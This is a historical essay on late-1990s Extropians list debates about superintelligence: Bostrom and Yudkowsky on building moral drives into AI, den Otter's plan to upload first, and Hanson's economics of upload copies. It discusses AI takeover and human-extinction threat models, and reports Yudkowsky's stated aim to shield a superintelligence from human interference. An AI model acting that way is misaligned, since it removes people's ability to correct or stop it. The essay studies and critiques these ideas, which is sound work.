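Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, debated Yudkowsky on the list in early December 1998. He began his reply of 4 December by rejecting the claim that nobody knows what is right. He argued that people may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He added that they could easily write down many moral statements on which they all agreed.

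If people already know some simple moral truths, Bostrom continued, it is no longer clear they should bring about a Singularity no matter what. It may be morally better for people now alive to have the chance to survive into the world that follows, and that ought to affect when and how hard anyone pushes for a Singularity. If postponing it by a year would dramatically improve everyone's chances, he was fairly sure waiting would be right. He still thought it would be good if superintelligent beings existed, and also good if "we" got to become them.

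Bostrom expected Yudkowsky to object that the wish to survive is an accident of evolution. He answered that the laws of physics may also be arbitrary but are still real. He added that "good" is a word in a human language, so it would not be surprising if its meaning were related to human concerns.

Yudkowsky replied three hours later. He did not know that torturing innocent people for fun was wrong, but he thought there was at least a 90 per cent chance that it was not right, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He added that for him the ends could not justify the means, because any mind short of superintelligence was still bound by the rules of social cooperation. He argued that if letting people survive really was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, but not if the reasoning was wrong. If morality did not bind them at all, "we have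 a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying, which might leave nobody alive if it went badly.

He also feared that human morality might be wrong, which he saw as worse than being arbitrary. He wrote that someone five hundred years earlier could have defended a flat Earth by saying that "true" is a word in a human language. The analogy assumes that moral facts are as independent of people as the Earth's shape is, which was the point he and Bostrom disagreed about.

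When Bostrom explained that he didn't require complete certainty before calling something knowledge, Yudkowsky (1998) thought they were "basically in agreement", but they still drew very different conclusions. Someone who can be 90 per cent sure that torture is wrong can presumably also be fairly sure that killing everyone on Earth is wrong, and can take that into account when deciding what to build.

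Yudkowsky's (1998) reply of 6 December preserves Bostrom's most important objection in full. Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act on this was "a different question", which depended on how moral it was. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this would become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He therefore argued that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, and presumably connect them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival. He thought a delay of a year or two could be worth it if people used the time to fine-tune those goals.

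If Bostrom was right, people could not safely let a superintelligence decide whether humans should survive, even if an objective morality required it to protect them. The superintelligence might discover that requirement and understand it perfectly, yet have no motivation to follow it.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted. He challenged Bostrom to define "human", and imagined people condemned by an overly rigid definition to live for trillions of years, screaming throughout, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death to that. He estimated a 1 per cent chance that imposing values on an AI could get people into paradise where the alternative was extermination, then divided that by 100 because humans would need the same restraints.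 He thought any errors in the AI's starting values would either cancel out or grow as it improved itself, so he wanted to program it to seek correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

His warning about badly defined values is serious for anyone who wants to program a machine to ensure human survival, but it also applies to his own proposal. Someone would still have to specify what counts as a correct answer and make the AI care about finding it, and they could get either wrong.

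In the same message he wrote that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans would be as bad as torturing small children to death, and that he was far more certain that the first was evil. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that he did not know what is right. He may have meant that interfering with a mind's search for the truth would be wrong on any moral view, but it plainly was not wrong on Bostrom's view.

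Bostrom (1998) answered on 7 December that people did not have to spell out their morality completely, because a superintelligence could work out what they meant by words like "good" and how they intended to apply them. They did need to define a moral system that greatly valued their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. If they got this wrong, he wrote, "possibly we're fucked". But he thought Yudkowsky's nightmare unlikely, and suggested making it less likely with a clause that let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other rules. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed latching on to it early and getting into the driver's seat.

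Bostrom said he would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He thought it was too much to expect people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood. A few humans who refused to upload might be an inefficient use of resources, he argued, but the universe had enough for everyone to be generous. He also recommended that Yudkowsky favour human survival as a "moral insurance policy", in case human life turned out to have great moral value after a selfish superintelligence had destroyed it.

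The insurance argument works well even with the numbers Yudkowsky had given Hughes. If there is a 40 per cent chance that human awareness is good, and protecting it would take a tiny part of the universe's resources, then doing so seems worthwhile. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence that knew whether human awareness was good would need no insurance, but Bostrom wanted the insurance for the case in which it did not know, or knew and did not care.

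The next day another member, John Clark, objected that nobody could outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind, and that hardwiring its actions would only make it more likely to go insane. Bostrom replied that the trick was to choose its values wisely, so that it would not want to hurt anyone: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." This also answered Yudkowsky, who had spoken of "coercions", as if the AI would already want something else and its programmers would be holding it back.

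The argument came up again in February 1999, when a member asked Yudkowsky why he should mind if people gave superintelligences a basic respect for human rights but left their intellects otherwise unfettered, since they would discover any objective morality either way. In the same message, Yudkowsky argued that an initial goal such as "make humans happy" would lead an AI to form further goals with somewhat different priorities, and that these could conflict with the original. Yet he also believed that a superintelligence would abandon arbitrary goals once it learned the truth. If so, it would correct a mistaken respect for human rights, and starting with one would do little lasting harm. If not, the goals people gave it at the start might last, so people had good reason to choose them carefully.

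### "That-which-is-right"

On 1 August 1999, Yudkowsky declined to side with either More or den Otter. He said he did not care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because it was "not my job to care about that sort of thing". He expected the first superintelligences to decide, and if den Otter turned himself into one, Yudkowsky would accept his word. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew "zip" about what really mattered, and that everyone else knew zip as well, "plus a lot of erroneous preconceptions".

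Yudkowsky did not side with Moravec, whom he called "only half a fanatic" making the same mistake as everyone else from the opposite side. He said he would move against Moravec if Moravec actually advocated human extinction or tried to program it into the first AIs. He would do the same to anyone who advocated human survival at all costs or tried to program in Asimov's Laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people. He said he had no allegiance to AIs either, and would move against them if he thought they would cause harm. He served "an unspecified that-which-is-right", and to that end he would try to create a superintelligence and "protect it from interference".

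This position was more even-handed than the views people sometimes attribute to him, but less neutral than he thought. He could not have judged whether AIs would cause harm without some idea of what harm was, and he had just said he had none. Bostrom had also not asked for unconditional human survival, since he had allowed for democratic changes and for people turning into something else. A designer could give human lives a good deal of weight without programming in either extinction or unconditional survival. Protecting a superintelligence from interference could also mean protecting it from people trying to save their lives.

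In *Dreams of Transcendence*, posted in September 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped that it would turn out to include endless growth for every human being. *The Singularitarian Principles* repeats this hope, but he refused to wish for any such future if it went against the ultimate good.

### Den Otter on whose goals they are

Den Otter and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in March 2000. Yudkowsky had written that what superintelligences called right would have nothing to do with dominance, and would be a form of reasoning that he and den Otter would inevitably accept if they were smart enough. If both of them were Minds, and an objective third Mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. He argued that if the goals of different minds converged at all, those goals should behave like the other things that minds converge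 on whatever their initial opinions, "which we usually call 'facts'". He thought any other outcome was about as likely as "convergence to chickenhood".

On 18 March den Otter told Yudkowsky that it was "exactly the other way around". He wrote that goals depend on the observer by default and, as far as anyone knows, must do so. He asked for evidence to the contrary and called objective morality "wild speculation". His request was fair, because two minds can agree on every fact and still have conflicting goals. Yudkowsky had described what convergence would look like if it happened, but den Otter doubted that it would happen at all.

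Den Otter also asked how an AI would know when it had found true objective meaning. Yudkowsky expected the AI to reach a point where it would probably have discovered any objective morality that existed, so failing to find one by then would be evidence that there was none. Den Otter replied that the answer would always be an educated guess, and that if minds could keep improving without limit, the search might never end.

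Den Otter argued that a superintelligence with any goal must stay in existence to pursue it, and so needs control over its surroundings. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so it will rank them by threat and benefit. He wrote that he would not be much surprised if "might makes right" turned out to be one of the eternal truths. The argument about survival and control is plausible, and it gives ordinary humans a reason to worry about minds that bear them no ill will. But den Otter also concluded that such a mind would probably become completely selfish, which doesn't follow, because a mind that wanted above all to protect people would also need to stay in existence. He had also insisted that goals vary with the observer, yet he expected nearly all superintelligences to share the same one.

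### The ten per cent

By 26 March Yudkowsky had made a partial concession. He had corrected his terminology, saying that observer-biased goals were the artefacts of evolution. Even if all goals depended on the observer, he wrote, people could still build a Sysop without such a bias. Sysop was his name for a single superintelligence that would enforce basic rules among all other minds, as an operating system does among programs. People could then design impartiality, whether or not there was any moral truth to discover.

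In his reply to den Otter that day, he still felt drawn to the idea that humans understood no more of what was going on than Neanderthals round a campfire, and that they would all look like idiots for trying to control any of it. He thought of this as a happy ending. But he could not reasonably put the chance that "we *are* right" below 10 per cent, so he had to prepare for that case by thinking about what instructions to give a Sysop. Eight months earlier he had said that he knew nothing, but now a 10 per cent chance was enough to make human ideas about a good outcome part of his planning.

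Yudkowsky said that if the universe had no objective purpose, "altruism is what I'd use" as a goal. Den Otter dismissed altruism as a survival strategy of selfish genes, useful only to weak creatures that depended on one another. Yudkowsky answered that selfishness had also evolved and was no less arbitrary. He did not care why evolution had given him an ability as long as it gave the right answers, just as he would not care if a pocket calculator had grown on a tree.

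This is a good reply, but Yudkowsky had earlier dismissed the wish to survive as genetic puppet strings. If altruism can be worth keeping whatever its origin, so can the wish to survive, and altruism towards people who want to live would normally include helping them live. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion. He wrote that altruism was "at the core, inertia", and that any objective purpose would take precedence over it. Ordinary humans could therefore rely on his altruism only if no such purpose was found, or if the purpose turned out to support altruism.

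The same post contains a stronger argument against Yudkowsky's older view, though he used it for another purpose. Den Otter had suggested that a superintelligence might discover that pleasure was inherently good and rebuild itself to feel it. Yudkowsky replied that a mind judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it would not make a change just because the new version would approve. By that reasoning, a seed AI that started with an arbitrary goal would usually keep it, since losing a goal rarely helps to achieve it. *Singularity Analysis* had predicted that such goals would fade. In March 2000 Yudkowsky still expected false goals to "disappear from the mirror" as the mind came to reflect the truth, and he repudiated the older view only later.

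## Whether the first people to upload would spare the rest

Den Otter expected superintelligences to be selfish whether they began as humans or machines, so he wanted to become one before anybody else did. He defended this plan against Yudkowsky in several long exchanges between March 1999 and March 2000. If he was right, the first people to upload would have both the means and a motive to get rid of everyone else, and ordinary humans would have as much to fear from them as from AI.

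### Den Otter's case for going first

On 25 March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power other than oneself, whether it began as a program or a person, is an unacceptable threat, because no human can predict what it will do and everyone is at its mercy. He concluded that anyone thinking rationally would put off the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until they could become a Power themselves. Meanwhile he wanted to leave Earth, perhaps for Mars, to escape a war fought with nanotechnology.

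Michael Lorrey objected that if everyone guards against even one other person becoming a Power before them, nobody will ever upload, since someone has to be first. He thought it was a matter of trust, and suggested giving candidates lie detector tests and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that he trusted no one. He said the rich could bribe the investigators, and even a sincerely kind person might turn into a genocidal Power after uploading. He proposed a group whose members would pool their money and brainpower and transcend at the same moment, so that each had an equal chance. He had no idea what would happen next, but said it "wouldn't be a human problem anymore".

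By March 2000 den Otter had added that the procedure should be tested on rodents, dogs and monkeys, then run by a "dumb" computer with no aims of its own. The computer might put the participants into separate capsules and shoot them into space, or load them into a single medium where they could fight or merge. He expected several superintelligences created together to prefer compromise to war.

Den Otter said that anyone could join. In August 1999 he wrote that people excluded themselves by not caring or by giving up, and that if they stayed out for fear that the others would cheat them, they would "die like the lemmings they are". But he also expected uploading to remain an expensive laboratory technology that never reached the general public, so most people could not have joined even if they had heard of the offer.

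Den Otter argued that outsiders would benefit too, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted in July 1999. He reasoned that if the uploaded people kept the main parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the others would probably compromise rather than risk a lethal conflict over it. In his view, if their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than if an AI had become superintelligent first. He put the chance of survival at better than 10 per cent for everyone, and at up to 50 per cent for those taking part.

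The most den Otter offered ordinary humans depended on a group formed out of self-interest containing enough altruists, and on those altruists remaining altruistic after uploading. Yet he expected a superintelligence to lose its altruism and to see humans as microbes that might give rise to competitors. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that personalities would change beyond recognition. He granted that humanity might then be no worse off than with an AI, but said that waiting for uploading would leave more time for a war that killed everybody.

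### What would be left of the person

Yudkowsky first answered, in March 1999, that people had no separate fates to compete over. He saw effectively no chance that some humans would transcend with their selves intact while others died. If your self survives the change, he asked den Otter, you wouldn't kill off your fellow humans, would you?

Most people would say no, but den Otter was not a representative person to ask. Later that day, Yudkowsky described him as someone who wanted to climb into the Singularity "on a heap of backstabbed bodies". If uploading left a person's character intact, that person would be no safer for others than before.

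In January 2000 Yudkowsky argued that if becoming a Power might destroy den Otter's concern for other people, it was just as likely to destroy his concern for himself. Den Otter might overwrite himself with a more efficient mechanism and not care enough to preserve any continuity with the man he had been, in which case he would gain nothing by uploading first.

Den Otter denied that the two losses were equally likely, relying on his usual argument that every goal requires survival. That argument gives his claim little support, because it gives the resulting mind, whatever it is like, a reason to preserve itself but not to preserve anything den Otter would recognise as himself. He partly conceded this when he answered that he might stop caring about continuity, but wanted to make that decision himself.

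Yudkowsky trusted no human, including himself, to be the first upload. He said he would rather trust the AI he planned to build, because he could read its source code and because human minds had not evolved to survive changes to their basic design. He guessed that an organisation able to upload somebody would choose a person like Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member known for respecting other people's goals. Crocker replied that in the organisation's place he would not trust himself.

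Yudkowsky also argued that altruism was the best strategy even for a selfish person. He wrote that if den Otter ever became rich enough to go it alone, somebody would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". That threat is a good reason to behave well while one still needs other people's help and tolerance, but not after becoming a Power. A careful egoist could also hide his plans until then.

### One winner in a thousand

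Den Otter's plan depended on a simultaneous upload, which Yudkowsky thought physically implausible. Even if everyone started at once, the uploads would then begin improving themselves, and a small lead would grow into a decisive one unless someone kept them all level. Den Otter thought simple AIs might manage this up to a point, but admitted that eventually it would be "every upload for himself".

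The two men also disagreed about testing. Den Otter wanted to follow the animal trials with human ones, preferably on people who did not understand what they could become by uploading, and suggested keen computer gamers. Yudkowsky asked if he planned to grab derelicts off the street. Choosing volunteers because they don't understand the stakes is a poor start for a project that promises to treat outsiders decently. A successful scan also wouldn't show what happens when an upload begins to alter its own mind. To address this, den Otter proposed running slowed-down copies of oneself with different settings, then ending them or merging with them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind.

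Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI by about 2020. He put the first upload at about 2040, based on an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, and thought the process would probably destroy the brain. He did not expect harmless uploading for large numbers of people until about 2060. He regarded the earliest uploads as suicide volunteers, and pointed out that if they did turn out to be charitable, uploading in the second wave would be much safer.

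In the thread "Uploads and betrayal", at the end of 1999, Yudkowsky nevertheless offered to help. If the group ever got that far, he would start all its members up together and walk away, or write an AI to do the job. Den Otter said that Yudkowsky could probably be trusted more than most people and called a specialised uploading AI an elegant compromise. Although den Otter trusted no one, his plan now relied on an outsider or on an AI written by one. Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the debate on 12 March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* and concluded more generally that a suitable AI could also do anything den Otter wanted a human group to do.

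Two days later he tried to settle the whole question by comparing two probabilities. By his estimate, box A, an AI that would protect everyone, offered at least a 30 per cent chance of survival, and box B, uploading without such an AI, offered any given person no more than 0.1 per cent. He argued that only the larger number mattered and that "everything else is irrelevant."

Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. Yudkowsky answered, "30% I pulled out of thin air." The 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry, because if a thousand people upload and only one can win, each has one chance in a thousand. That arithmetic is correct if only one person can win, which was one of the things in dispute.

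On 18 March Yudkowsky retreated to a range of probabilities and defended it. He argued that the AI would succeed if its designers could give it stable goals of their choosing. Anyone who put the chance below 10 per cent had to be over 90 per cent sure that this was impossible or that some hostile goal would override theirs, and he thought nobody knew enough to be that sure. But a low estimate doesn't always need special knowledge. If success requires six separate things to go right, each as uncertain as a coin toss, the chance of success is under 2 per cent.

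Den Otter still accepted 10 to 70 per cent as "reasonable enough", while remarking that anyone facing an operation with such odds would want a cryonics team standing by. He then claimed the same range for uploads. They might make a deal, probably based on mutually assured destruction, in which nobody attacks because everybody can retaliate. If the deal failed, each would still have a 0.1 per cent chance in a fight to the death. Writing *d* for the probability of a deal, a member of a group of a thousand survives with probability:

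*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.001

If *d* is 30 per cent, this comes to 30.07 per cent. Nearly all of den Otter's chance therefore comes from the deal, and the 0.1 per cent that Yudkowsky had emphasized hardly matters unless peace is almost impossible.

Yudkowsky thought deterrence between Powers was almost impossible, because he expected whichever Power struck first to win. Deterrence also requires rough equality, so a group would have trouble keeping the peace if nobody could keep its members about equally powerful. Even if deterrence worked, it would protect only those who could retaliate, and ordinary humans could not.

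### The disputed 70 per cent

In "Uploads and betrayal", a critic, apparently den Otter, told Yudkowsky that there was "a pretty strong argument for extinction" and asked where "that 70% figure" came from. The exchange survives in a reply by Charlie Stross, a British science-fiction writer, who did not quote the message that introduced the figure.

The figure of 70 per cent most likely refers to the chance that superintelligences would spare humans. A critic objected to it by raising the possibility of extinction, which would be odd if the figure already meant the odds of extinction. Yudkowsky defended himself by asking "So why are we still here?" He argued that superintelligence must have arisen somewhere in the universe before, and that if superintelligences normally consumed everything within reach, one of them should have consumed the Earth.

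Two of his other estimates fit this reading. In August 1999 he called the benevolence of superintelligences a coin toss, and put its probability at 10 per cent on some days and 70 per cent on others. In March 2000 he described 70 per cent as a reasonable upper limit on "our chance of success". An earlier estimate conflicts with this reading. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, and so at least a 70 per cent chance of destruction, but there he was mainly worried about a war fought with nanotechnology.

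The absence of any visible sign of alien civilizations is weak support for any such estimate. Yudkowsky used it in November to answer an argument for extinction, and in March as a reason to go no higher than 70 per cent. Stross suggested that a Singularity might have happened so far away that no sign of it has reached us yet.

### Sharing the Solar System

Yudkowsky had a better argument for sharing, which did not depend on kindness. On 15 March 2000, when about six billion people were alive, he asked den Otter to choose between a guaranteed one six-billionth of the Solar System's mass and a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it.

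The Solar System has a mass of roughly 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, nearly all of it in the Sun. One six-billionth is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, somewhat more than the large asteroid Vesta. The gamble has exactly the same expected mass:

(1 ÷ 6,000,000,000) × 2 × 10³⁰ kg ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg

Yet nearly everyone would take the certain share, because a person's benefit from owning mass does not grow in proportion to the amount. The gamble is worth taking only if owning everything is more than six billion times as good as owning one Vesta. Yudkowsky made the same point about a group of a thousand, arguing that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. People with equal chances of winning therefore do better, by their own selfish standards, if they agree beforehand to divide the prize.

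Den Otter had said that only a superintelligence could know how much fun the extra mass would bring. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had to decide now whether he needed a peace treaty, so he had to rely on his own present judgement.

Den Otter said he would "of course" take the certain share, but only because the example's odds were so unrealistically bad. He argued that his real rivals were a small financial and technological elite, many of whom did not understand what they were working on. "Most people will simply never know what hit them," he wrote. Yudkowsky answered that den Otter's chances were still one in a thousand at best.

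Suppose, to favour den Otter, that there are only ten serious contenders with equal chances. Each should still prefer a certain tenth to a 10 per cent chance of everything, so a smaller elite has no more reason to fight. But the ten could agree to split everything among themselves, and a tenth each is far more than the six-billionth they would get by sharing with everyone. Ordinary humans have no chance of winning that they could trade for a share, so self-interest gives the ten no reason to include them. They would be included if people made the agreement before anyone knew who the contenders would be, or if some contenders cared about them. Yudkowsky's proposed AI would include them because he intended, out of altruism, to instruct it to give every human the same opportunity.

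Yudkowsky later took into account den Otter's complaint that the AI was a gamble too. He wrote that the AI offered a 10 to 70 per cent chance of 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, while uploading offered between a 0.0000001 and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁶. Uploading has the higher expected number of particles throughout these ranges, since its lowest value is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁵⁶, or 10⁴⁷, and the AI's highest is 7 × 10⁴⁶. His case for the AI therefore relies entirely on the extra particles being worth very little.

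That seems right for someone who wants a long and pleasant life. Den Otter replied that he wanted "threat control", not particles as such. To a person who fears every other Power, matter that someone else controls is a danger, so a fair share may not feel like enough. He said he would rather fight a thousand peers than one vastly superior Power.

### Years of plenty

Stross, who joined "Uploads and betrayal" on 29 November 1999, found the framework of the debate disturbing. He doubted that anyone knew enough about the brain to say uploading was possible. If important work happened inside each neuron, people might have underestimated the brain's complexity by ten or twelve orders of magnitude, and superintelligences would then be less far ahead of humans than everyone assumed.

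Stross argued that if Moravec's much lower estimate was right instead, a human mind would need so little computing capacity that there would be plenty for everyone. Superintelligences would compete with ordinary humans for resources only after growing enormously, for example by turning the whole Solar System into a Matrioshka brain, and that would take time. He saw the fear of the first uploads as "paranoia" because other people might have many years to follow them before any real shortage.

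Harvey Newstrom predicted that nothing the list discussed would cause mass deaths, because people would adapt as they always had. Eugene Leitl, another member, replied that human nature would soon stop being constant.

Plentiful resources remove one motive for killing people. Den Otter saw another, and wrote in March 2000 that even if scarcity never became a problem, "the security issue would still remain". The best time for a Power that feared rivals to act would be during Stross's years of plenty, while the people who might follow it were still helpless. But den Otter also held that a superintelligence could drop altruism once it was so far ahead that others no longer posed an immediate threat. If they posed no threat, it would have no security reason to kill them, and during the years of plenty it would gain little by taking what they had.

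Den Otter did not show that the first uploads would want everyone else dead. But a Power that ignored ordinary humans could still kill them once it started taking planets apart, and Stross did not show that the first uploads would take care of anyone. Stross's window would help people who wanted to upload and had to wait for the price to fall, but those who never wanted to upload would still be on Earth when it closed.

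## What ordinary humans would be worth in an economy of uploads

Den Otter feared that whoever uploaded first would be a deadly threat to everyone else. Robin Hanson had already described a future in which ordinary humans lose their place in the economy without anyone attacking them, because uploads do the same work for less money. He worked out the idea over Christmas 1993, during his first year as a graduate student in economics, and *Extropy* published it in 1994.

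A person's "worth" can mean the price of their labour, or how much it matters morally what happens to them. The price depends largely on how many others can do the same work and how little they will accept for it. If a thousand nurses move to a town, the wages of the nurses already there may fall, even though they look after their patients as well as before and it would be just as bad if one of them died. In practice, though, a person with no other income can starve when their wages collapse, and whether that happens depends on property, taxes and welfare. Some transhumanists inferred people's moral importance directly from the price of their labour. Critics accused others of doing the same, sometimes unfairly.

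### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be so hard that people would learn to upload brains first. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, and Hanson thought people might do the same with a brain. Until uploading was possible, machines could help human workers but not replace them, so most wealth would still be people's ability to work.

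His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts without them. She may well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, so its wages must cover some minimum standard of living. She may agree even if the copy begins life in debt for its brain and body, provided it can earn enough to repay the loan.

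A copy of an uploaded lawyer is a trained adult from its first moment, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories make hardware. Uploads willing to copy themselves will keep doing so until wages fall to the lowest level they will accept. Even if most uploads dislike the idea, a small minority is enough, as long as it has too many members to collude to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person. In trades that no upload has learned, copies can borrow money to train. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

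Low wages would also change what uploads were like. Those who valued life even when it was hard would multiply, and investors would look for them because they were the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever earned a line of copies the highest long-term return, and to eliminate "frills" that did not make anyone more productive. Children would usually be a poor investment. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture, knowing that the copy would probably run out of money and lose its body. It might regard this as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

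In July 2000 a list member named Brown objected that uploads would also buy things, which should support wages. Hanson replied that including this effect did not change the result and referred Brown to a formal model. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise wages by making human workers more productive, but once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. More customers create more work, but employers have little reason to pay much more than the price of a computer if that is all another worker costs.

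### An illustration with two workers

In another post that month, Hanson compared hiring a human for $50,000 a year with hiring an upload for $500. The other figures in the following example are invented. Suppose two ordinary humans each earn $50,000 a year. One has no savings, and the other owns shares worth $200,000 that pay 5 per cent a year. Uploads then cut both humans' wages to $500, the economy booms, and income from shares rises tenfold.

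| | Yearly income before uploads | Yearly income after uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Human with no savings | $50,000 | $500 |
| Human with $200,000 in shares | $60,000 | $100,500 |
| Each upload | – | $500 |

An upload can live on $500, but a human who needs $10,000 for food and shelter cannot. Let *c* be a person's yearly income from capital before the change, *g* the factor by which it grows, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ the old and new wage. The person gains if:

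(*g* − 1) × *c* > *w*₀ − *w*₁

In this example, a worker comes out ahead if 9 × *c* exceeds $49,500, which means their shares paid more than $5,500 a year. A worker with no capital loses however large the boom is. The two workers differ only in what they own, since they did the same job equally well and can suffer equally.

Hanson advised ordinary humans to spread their wealth over assets such as mutual funds and real estate, to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages, and to save more if they could do neither. He recommended the same strategy in case AI came before uploads. He said people who did not want many copies of themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". In remarks that appear in *Racing Toward The Spike*, he predicted that the typical copy would live near subsistence, while someone who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into "fabulous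 wealth".

### Why Hanson opposed delay and segregation

Hanson thought that a ban in one country would only move the research to another, and that even under a world government people might upload in secret. Computers would keep getting cheaper during any delay, so the eventual change would be more sudden and more likely to cause unrest. The first few dozen people to upload might then fill almost every job with billions of copies before anyone else could. He therefore argued that people who cared about equality should want uploading sooner. But this argument mainly concerns equality among people who hope to be copied. Someone with no savings and no wish to upload might prefer a delay, which would give them years to save or to campaign for a pension.

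He also warned against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic". Short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they have tall friends, and they know that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary humans, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions, so they would have little reason to seize anyone's property. The uploads he described would make this harder. He imagined some about 7 millimetres tall that moved and thought about 260 times as fast as a human. For one of them, an hour's conversation with an ordinary human would last almost eleven days.

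If voters demanded protection, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to whoever would otherwise lose. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. In the illustration, $10,000 a year would barely keep the human with no savings alive, yet it is twenty times the $500 each upload lives on. If uploads cannot survive on less than that $500, they cannot pay the tax out of their wages, so employers would have to pay more for each upload and would probably run fewer.

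In July 2000, Finney doubted that uploads would like the results of their own choices. In his example, a thousand copies earning a million dollars each might all want to stop copying, but each might have good reason to make one more copy, until there were a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Hanson answered that a new worker hurts competing workers but benefits others at least as much, and that the usual argument against a larger population relies on an ethical rule about wealth per person. Total earnings in Finney's example are a billion dollars either way. The extra copying adds 999,000 lives, so whether the uploads gain depends on whether it is good to create people who will be poor but glad to be alive.

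Hanson also told Finney that some redistribution would leave every creature, upload or not, better off. Two days later, he argued that the winners would gain more than the losers lost, and so could compensate them. He admitted that people usually don't arrange such transfers, and again advised people to diversify.

Finney expected workers to vote for restrictions well before this, because "morality and economic interest often travel together". Hanson had suggested that economic interest might have the opposite effect, with people who benefited from uploads managing not to see them. Neither man seems to have expected the public to decide what it owed uploads based on what uploads could feel or want.

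### People with nothing to invest

Two years earlier, Paul Hughes (1998) had asked in *A Challenge To All Extropians/Free Martketeers* what would happen to people who lost their jobs to automation and had too little invested to live on. He supported free markets, but he asked whether such people would inevitably die, and whether the young would do worst because they had had less time to save.

Dan Clemmensen replied that unaugmented humans would be "completely economically obsolete" and could at best hope for altruism from transhumans. Hughes pointed out that people who starved during the earlier stages of automation would not live to receive any help, and that several members of the list had given altruism a bad name. Clemmensen thought most people do a good deed once it is cheap enough, so better technology should lead to more help. He promised that if he ever had a "universal factory box",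 he would make a free one for anybody who asked. By "obsolete" he meant only that nobody would need to hire humans, and he still wanted all of them to make the transition.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick proposed a guaranteed minimum income, which he took from Robert Theobald's work in the 1960s. According to *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Theobald was one of 34 left-wing intellectuals who had signed a letter calling for a basic income because they expected automation to destroy jobs. Hanson replied that no constitutional entitlement is inviolable, since a disruptive transition might also disrupt the government meant to pay, and suggested that people buy private insurance now. Broderick (1998), in *Minimum income*, answered that the money would be a dividend from the automated economy. He complained that when Australia sold a large part of its public telephone company, about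 a third of families bought shares and made a quick profit on something that had belonged to everyone.

Hanson's doubt about governments is reasonable, but it also applies to his own advice. An insurer has to survive the transition, and a shareholder needs courts that still enforce property rights when most of the economy consists of uploads. In May, Paul Hughes was still waiting for a good answer about what would happen to displaced people. Some members had told him they would find other jobs, without naming any, and others had said they would most likely die.

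Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, an Extropian who designed software that recommended books and films, equated wealth with fundamental value. He once told Goertzel, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who could not pay it should suffocate, though in person he was unfailingly generous. Chislenko also felt that companies had made millions from his ideas and paid him far too little. That complaint makes sense only if his ideas were worth more than anyone had paid for them, in which case wealth is not a reliable measure of value.

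In the same essay, from September 2000, Goertzel allowed that free markets might be the best way to help the disadvantaged. But he noted that Extropians wrote little about how the wealth would reach these people, and wondered how seriously Extropians took the idea. This criticism applies less to Hanson, who explained how ordinary humans could share in the gains and why they might fail to, than to Moravec. When the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec in 1993 about the social effects of robots, he replied that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Dery refused to compare failed reptiles with people on the lowest rungs of society, and Moravec said that he would. Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

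In about 1995 or 1996, Goertzel argued on the extropians list that compassion, by which he meant acting for others without asking for anything in return, was an ethical universal. He remembered a few angry refutations and no real discussion, but his memory is hard to check because most posts were still private then. He wanted a "humanist transhumanism", and worried that cyborg despots might one day sell air at fifty dollars a cubic metre and cite the Extropians to show that humans were obsolete anyway.

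### The Hanson–Hughes debate

James Hughes, of the World Transhumanist Association, attacked Hanson's paper in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a vast population of uploads worked for the cost of their electricity and disk space while a few successful ones ruled. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and objected on the Association's mailing list. Hanson and Hughes (2007) published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

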